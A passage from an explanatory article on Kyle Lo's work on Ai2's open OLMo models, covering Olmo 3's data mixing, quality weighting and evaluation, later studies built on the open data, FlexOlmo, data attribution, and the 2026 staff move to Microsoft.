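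pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R

Nⱼ is the number of tokens available from the source, R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the most times the model may see the source. For Olmo 3, the team allowed roughly four to seven repetitions. Mathematical web pages supplied 34.1 billion tokens for a run of 5.93 trillion, so their maximum share was between 2.3% and 4.0%. Their actual share was 2.6%, which suggests that the supply of text probably mattered as much as its usefulness in setting the share.

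Several of the findings are useful outside Ai2. Models with only one million parameters ranked mixtures unreliably, but rankings from models with 15 million or more mostly matched those from billion-parameter models. The number of trial runs needed grew in proportion to the number of sources, at about three per source. A compromise between the mixture with the best predicted score and the pool's natural proportions performed better than that mixture, because the predictions contained errors.

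The other difficulty was that the sources kept changing. The PDFs, for instance, were ready much later than the rest. *Olmix* avoids starting again by treating the unchanged sources as a single source with fixed internal proportions. Suppose a mixture is 25%, 25% and 50%, and a fourth source arrives. If new trials show that the old mixture should supply 40% of the text and the new source 60%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

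Chen and colleagues tested this through five successive changes to the data, which ended with 64 sources and topics. Recalculating the whole mixture each time took 832 small runs and improved the average score by 12.2% over the natural proportions. Reusing the old mixture took 216 runs and improved the score by 11.6%. With about the same number of runs as reuse, full recalculation improved it by only 10.8%.

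Reuse works less well when old and new sources help with the same tasks. New code, for example, changes how many web pages about software a model needs, so the team recalculated that topic's share as well. This raised the gain to 12.0% with 272 runs. The final comparisons used models with a billion parameters, much smaller than Olmo 3. The percentages are gains over natural proportions, not over a mixture that an experienced developer had adjusted by hand. At midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues found no improvement from the chosen web proportions and went back to the natural ones.

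### Repeating the better text

The mixture sets how much text to take from each topic, but not which documents to take. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, using a system that Alexander Wettig had developed with Lo and others, and then sorted the pages in each topic into 20 levels of quality. The team repeated the best pages several times and used fewer of the others, whereas most developers would set a cutoff and keep everything above it.

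An invented example shows the difference. A pool has 20 billion tokens of high quality, 30 billion of middling quality and 50 billion of low quality, and the training budget is 60 billion. The figures are in billions of tokens:

| Quality | Pool | Taken with a cutoff | Weight | Taken with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Middling | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Low | 50 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
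| Total | 100 | 60 | | 60 |

Both methods fill the budget, but the weights show the model the high-quality text twice. Olmo 3 used a smooth curve instead of three weights. It discarded the lowest-quality 40% of each topic, and the number of repetitions rose to a maximum of seven for the top 5%. For each topic, the area under the curve had to match the amount of text the mixture required.

In trials with billion-parameter models, the curve did better than cutoffs at the top 50%, 30%, 10% and 5% on every group of tests. It scored 0.740 bits per byte for mathematics, against 0.843 for the best cutoff, and 0.719 for code, against 0.880. Combining the curve with the topic mixture worked better than using either alone. These are large differences for a change in sampling, though the team lacked the resources to repeat the comparison at full size.

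The quality classifier's good examples were mainly answers to instructions, conversations with chatbots and explanations from a Reddit forum, and its bad examples were ordinary web pages. It therefore favours text that resembles a helpful answer. That suits a model that will become an assistant, but it is open to the objection that Soldaini, Lo and their colleagues had raised in *Dolma* to the term "quality filters". Seven repetitions give the classifier much more influence than Dolma's filters had.

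### Tests for small experiments

All these choices relied on small models, which do badly on most of the tests that developers care about. A model with a billion parameters may solve no programming problems, whichever text it trained on. The team therefore made two sets of tests. The easy set measures the probability a model assigns to a prewritten correct answer, which can improve long before the model can produce the answer itself. In the main set, larger models answer the questions or write working code. The easy set is useful because the two sets ranked models in a similar order.

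The probability a model assigns to one correct program is only a proxy for its ability to write one, because many correct programs can solve the same problem. For most programming languages, the team had no human solutions to measure against, so it used solutions written by an OpenAI model.

The team also had to find out which tests gave steady results. It used the method from *Signal and Noise* (2025), by David Heineman, Lo and others, which compares how much a test's scores differ between models with how much one model's score varies during training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared scores from the last 50 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with scores from 10 outside models trained with about the same amount of computation. If scores varied as much between neighbouring checkpoints as between different models, a small gain on that test meant little. They dropped BoolQ, a set of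 yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between answering mostly yes and mostly no. They kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict the output of a piece of code, but left it out of the averages because its scores were too noisy.

Steadier tests partly address the danger of running many experiments, because fewer candidates win by chance, but a steady test can still measure the wrong thing. Lo also worked on *Fluid Benchmarking* (2025), which chooses questions to suit each model's ability, much as some computerised exams do for people. Olmo 3's tests more simply gave every model the same questions.

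### Midtraining Olmo 3

For the second stage, the team wanted 100 billion tokens that would improve mathematics, code, general knowledge, instruction following and step-by-step reasoning. Researchers worked on these areas in parallel and tested their own datasets in microanneals. For mathematics alone, they ran 80 trials of 25 sources. Five times, the team combined the promising datasets and tested the whole mixture in a full run. It also gave the resulting models some assistant training to check that the gains persisted.

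Some of the best synthetic maths data came from Meta's Llama models, whose licence would have required Ai2 to put "Llama" in its own model's name. The team therefore recreated the data with Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model with more permissive terms.

Two deliberately lopsided mixtures bear on the debate that Lo had described. One left out mathematics, code and reasoning, and the other left out question answering and instructions:

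| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| No question answering or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 |

The results support the domain view for mathematics and code, where adding relevant text clearly raised scores. On general questions, filling the extra space with web pages and question-answering data did no better than the final mixture, so there was little reason to specialise further in that direction.

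Small formatting details could also ruin a result. When the team included the special markers that separate speakers in a chat, the model began to produce them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. The model could probably still do the mathematics, but the scoring program could no longer find its answers.

The team searched the midtraining data for test questions and found complete test sets in some public collections. Removing them lowered the scores on several tests, including DROP, a reading test. The team had also removed more than 60,000 legitimate training examples for DROP, so the lower scores don't prove that the earlier ones came from memorised answers. GSM8K scores rose after the removal.

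A third, shorter stage trained Olmo 3 to handle about 65,000 tokens at once, eight times as many as before. The academic PDFs were essential to this stage because they supplied millions of long documents. The stage also lowered the larger model's average mathematics score by about eight points.

### Olmo 3 and its rivals

Training the 32-billion-parameter model and turning it into a reasoning model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million at market rates, without the earlier experiments. They compared the model, before any assistant training, with others of its time:

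| Model | Training data | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Open | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Open | 53.9 | 20.5 | 75.3 | 79.1 |
| Marin 32B | Open | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 | 80.3 |
| Apertus 70B | Open | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Secret | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Secret | 63.2 | 41.6 | 80.2 | 73.5 |

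Olmo 3 scored well above Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus in mathematics and code. In the other two columns, it scored about the same as Marin and OLMo 2. Most of the progress since OLMo 2 was therefore in mathematics and code, the areas the new data targeted.

Olmo 3's results were less favorable on four tests that the team set aside and did not run until after the release. On the mathematics test, Olmo 3 scored 29.6 and Qwen 2.5 scored 40.7, a gap of 11 points, compared with 3 on the mathematics tests the team used every day. Olmo 3's lead over Marin shrank from 13 points to 3. The pattern was the same on the code test. The difference could come from the tests themselves, since there was only one unseen test in each subject, but it is what one would expect if the team had fitted its data too closely to the tests it used every day. Some of the synthetic mathematics data started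 from the training questions of MATH, one of those everyday tests.

The reasoning version did better against its rivals. Ai2 trained it for three more weeks and released it as Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B. Qwen remained ahead on programming problems (90.2 to 83.3) and graduate-level science questions (67.3 to 57.5), but it was trained on about six times as many tokens. By January 2026, K2-V2, a larger model with open data, had passed Olmo 3 in mathematics with a score of 72.9, and newer open-weight models have since outperformed all of these by a wide margin.

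## The case for open training data and the move to Microsoft, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Lo gave a talk on OLMo's data at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. He argued in *The OLMo Cookbook* that companies rarely describe the text they train their models on, and that even open-weight models often come without their data or instructions for recreating it. This makes it hard for researchers to find out how training data affects a model's capabilities, risks and limitations. Lo had encountered the problem himself in 2020, because RoBERTa's training text was unreleased.

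In January 2026 Lo met Patty Murray, a US senator for Washington state, to talk about fully open AI. A month later, in a talk at UT Austin, he said that people who have a model's data, code and checkpoints can go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the training text and see what happens, as well as examine the finished model.

### Tracing an ability to its data

A Georgia Tech study is an example of what open data makes possible. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for the training text that helps the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reason about people's feelings and intentions. They measured this ability with SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

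Training on any text nudges a model's parameters in some direction. The team calculated that direction for each document and for each test question. Training on a document should help with a question if their directions agree and hurt if they oppose each other. The results for single documents were too noisy to use, so the team averaged them by category. It used the 576 categories from WebOrganizer, which combine 24 topics with 24 formats and which the Olmo 3 team had used to sort its web pages. The team sampled 5.68 million of Dolma 3's roughly 1.26 billion distinct documents, taking up to 10,000 from each category.

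It then compared SocialIQA with tests of science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge. Those three drew on much the same categories, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 among them, but their correlations with SocialIQA were only 0.06 to 0.22. SocialIQA relied more on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads.

Some details of this map are uncertain. The category that helped SocialIQA most was, oddly, customer support text about literature, which hurt performance on all three other tests. When the team took into account whether the model had answered correctly, the same category became the most helpful for science reasoning.

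To check the map, the team made the model unlearn the most influential documents on a topic, then compared the effect with that of unlearning random documents on the same topic. Across 72 such pairs, unlearning the influential documents typically lowered SocialIQA accuracy by 1.6 points more than unlearning the random ones. For the two knowledge tests, the difference was 0.2 points or less, and the margin of error included zero. For science reasoning, unlearning the random documents did slightly more damage. The method therefore found text that matters for social reasoning, but not clearly for the other abilities tested.

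Even this much would have been impossible with a secret corpus, because the calculation requires the documents themselves. In Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), Matlin said that safety researchers could not try out new ways of auditing models if they had to rely on private labs. Even with open data, the work still took a lot of computing, equivalent to about 37,000 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor.

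In the August 2026 version, Matlin and colleagues also tested Comma and DCLM-Baseline, two other models with open data. Unlearning again did selective damage, but which text was helpful varied by model. Ai2 had meant Dolma, OLMo's training data, to stand in for commercial training data. If the helpful text varies even among open models, the OLMo results are a poor guide to the text behind a commercial model. That strengthens Lo's complaint about secrecy but makes OLMo less useful as a substitute for the models most people use.

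Lo's argument covers risks as well as abilities such as the one the study examined. On risks, Ai2 cites other outside research on its models, which found unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Apart from Ai2's submission on copyright, Lo does not appear to have commented publicly on how governments should regulate AI, or on alignment or catastrophic risk. The closest text is the ethics statement on misuse in the first OLMo paper, which Lo wrote with Groeneveld and colleagues.

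### FlexOlmo

Some text can't go into a public corpus. Privacy law stops hospitals from sharing patient records, for instance, and a publisher may be willing to help train a model but not to hand over its archive. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can learn from such collections while they stay with their owners. Lo was one of its 23 authors.

The team started with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each layer of the model contains a block called a feedforward network. A data owner downloads the model, adds a copy of these blocks, called an expert, and trains the copy on their private text while the downloaded model stays frozen. The owner sends back the expert and keeps the text. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the experts remain similar enough to work together, although no owner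 has seen another's data.

The final model has all the experts side by side in each layer, and a router decides which ones to use for each token:

y = Σ softmax(rᵢ · x) Mᵢ(x)

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the token, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and rᵢ is a list of numbers that describes the expert's kind of text. The score rᵢ · x is higher when the token suits the expert. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the sum includes only the highest-scoring experts (four of the eight in the full model).

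Developers normally train a router on all the data at once, which would require the owners to pool their data. In FlexOlmo, each owner calculates a first version of its part of the router, rᵢ, from samples of its own text and then trains it together with its expert. If an owner withdraws, the people running the model delete that owner's expert and rᵢ, and the rest of the model works without further training.

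The team tried this with seven collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It compared FlexOlmo with the public model, with a single expert and with Branch-Train-Merge, an older method that trains whole models separately and averages their predictions:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics | Code | News writing | Poetry | Average of all tests |
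|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 28.0 | 41.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 59.4 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 52.4 |

The mathematics expert lost much of its ability to write news and poetry, while FlexOlmo kept most of the expert's gain and improved on the public model elsewhere. Shi and colleagues report a 41% improvement over the public model, but the two models' averages differ by only 24%. Much of that difference comes from mathematics and code, which the public model could hardly do. Without them, the average rises by about 6 points instead of 10.

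Keeping the data apart can lower performance. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, the model trained on combined data got through only half the data and scored 46.3.

Withdrawal worked as intended in the one case the team reported. Deleting the news expert lowered the score for news writing and barely changed the others.

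An expert can still leak some of its training text. The team gave its models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and counted a document as leaked if any of ten attempts reproduced the next part almost exactly. The rate was 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone, 0.7% for FlexOlmo and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the documents. For sensitive records, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a way of training that mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any one document.

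No outside data owner took part, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The team assembled the "private" collections from text it already had. Withdrawal depends on whoever runs the model, and any copy already downloaded would keep the expert. The method doesn't help people whose writing is in the public model's web text, since that part can't be removed.

### Negotiating credit

FlexOlmo lets data owners choose whether to take part, but it doesn't settle what they should get in return. Lo worked on that question with three researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call the present arrangement "socially unsustainable". Writers have little say over whether companies train on their work, and people who use a chatbot can't tell when it is repeating someone else's work.

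They doubt that any single rule for crediting sources could work, because people want different things from credit. A novelist may agree to training in return for payment, while an academic may give the text away and want citations. They therefore propose a separate negotiation for each use of a model. Participants would first identify everyone with a stake in that use, then bargain over what the credit should achieve, such as income for writers or sources that readers can check. Finally, they would settle what deserves credit (such as a factual claim or a plot), how to detect it and which sources to show first.

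Detection is the hard part technically. A service could credit text that resembles the model's answer. This is easy for people to understand, but resemblance doesn't show that the model used the text. It could instead credit text that influenced the model, and Matlin and colleagues tried to measure this influence. That takes a great deal of computation for large models, and the credited text may look unrelated to the answer. In a model with separately trained experts, the router's choices could give a rough measure of each owner's contribution. Acknowledging everything that went into the model takes the least computation, but the company then has to disclose its data.

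When too many sources match, Wührl and colleagues suggest favouring rare material and the oldest source, so that nobody can earn credit by copying.

Wührl and colleagues' main real example is a deal between ProRata, an AI search company, and an organisation that represents 99% of the Danish news industry. ProRata's service answers questions from the publishers' articles and cites them, and the company promises on its website to give content partners half of the revenue. The deal shows that a well-organised group can get terms it accepts. It is weaker evidence for the framework as a whole, because it covers articles the service looks up, not text used in training. Wührl and colleagues acknowledge that the deal may not reflect what individual journalists want. They also expect bargaining power to shape the results, and compare the process to the long struggle over labour rights.

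Some of their standards would be awkward for Ai2. They want credit to reach the original writers even when a model trains on synthetic text, since a company could otherwise pass writing through another model to avoid paying for it. Ai2 made some of Olmo 3's mathematics data with Qwen, whose training text is secret, so Ai2 could not trace that data back to the original writers. They also warn about "data laundering", the commercial use of data collected by nonprofits. Dolma's licence permits such use.

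They criticise Microsoft, among other companies, because it rejects responsibility in its Copilot terms for any copyright infringement by users. Lo was working at Microsoft by June 2026, when the paper appeared at a conference. The paper lists his affiliations as the University of Washington and Ai2 and gives a university email address, but not his position at the university.

### From Ai2 to Microsoft

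Lo was still a research scientist at Ai2 when he gave his Austin talk on 17 February 2026, but he had left by May. He was one of many people to leave. On 12 March Ai2 announced the departure of its chief executive, Ali Farhadi. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, former chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and the researchers Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna.

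In May GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft. The new names were Lo, Soldaini, Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Ai2 had lost three of Olmo 3's five technical leaders and the researchers listed first on the Dolma, OLMo and OLMo 2 papers.

They joined the Superintelligence team, which Microsoft formed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had until then barred the company from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence and capped the computation it could use to train a model. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the team's aim as very advanced AI for particular problems, with limits that keep people in control. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi had taken charge of the team by August 2026 and described a long-term mission of making Microsoft self-sufficient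 in AI.

A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the former Ai2 staff were working on the team's core mission and on post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. GeekWire did not report Lo's duties. Lo does not appear to have explained the move publicly. Farhadi's stated reason was a chance to go beyond "what a frontier lab can do alone", which may not have been Lo's reason.

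Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, called the cost of open research on extremely large models "extraordinary" and said the board had to ask whether keeping pace with companies that spend billions was the best use of charitable funds.

Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen had provided for. People who spoke to GeekWire said the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with grants for specific proposals, and they expected it to favour practical applications over new open models. They also said Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same".

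### OLMo after the departures

Ai2 also said its mission was unchanged. It still had a $152 million, five-year project to build open AI for science, led by Noah Smith, who had stayed. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia were paying for the project, so Ai2 had some money from outside the fund for open models. But with so many of OLMo's builders gone, it was reasonable to doubt whether Ai2 would keep training new versions.

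So far it has continued, on a smaller scale. In October Ai2 (2026) presented two further projects from the family, Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, at a conference on language models. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes them as a modern replacement for Pythia, the 2023 models that many researchers still use to study how language models learn.

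Olmicro's training has the same three stages as Olmo 3's, and Ai2 released the data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints. On the tests Ai2 had developed for Olmo 3, the largest Olmicro averaged 56.5, about the same as SmolLM3, another open model of similar size that was trained on more than twice as many tokens. The scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest one's to within 0.3 points, which is useful for testing ideas on small models before scaling them up.

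Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors, so a university group could repeat it. The largest has less than a tenth as many parameters as the bigger Olmo 3 model. Ai2 has not yet shown that it can train another model as large as that Olmo 3 without the people who left.
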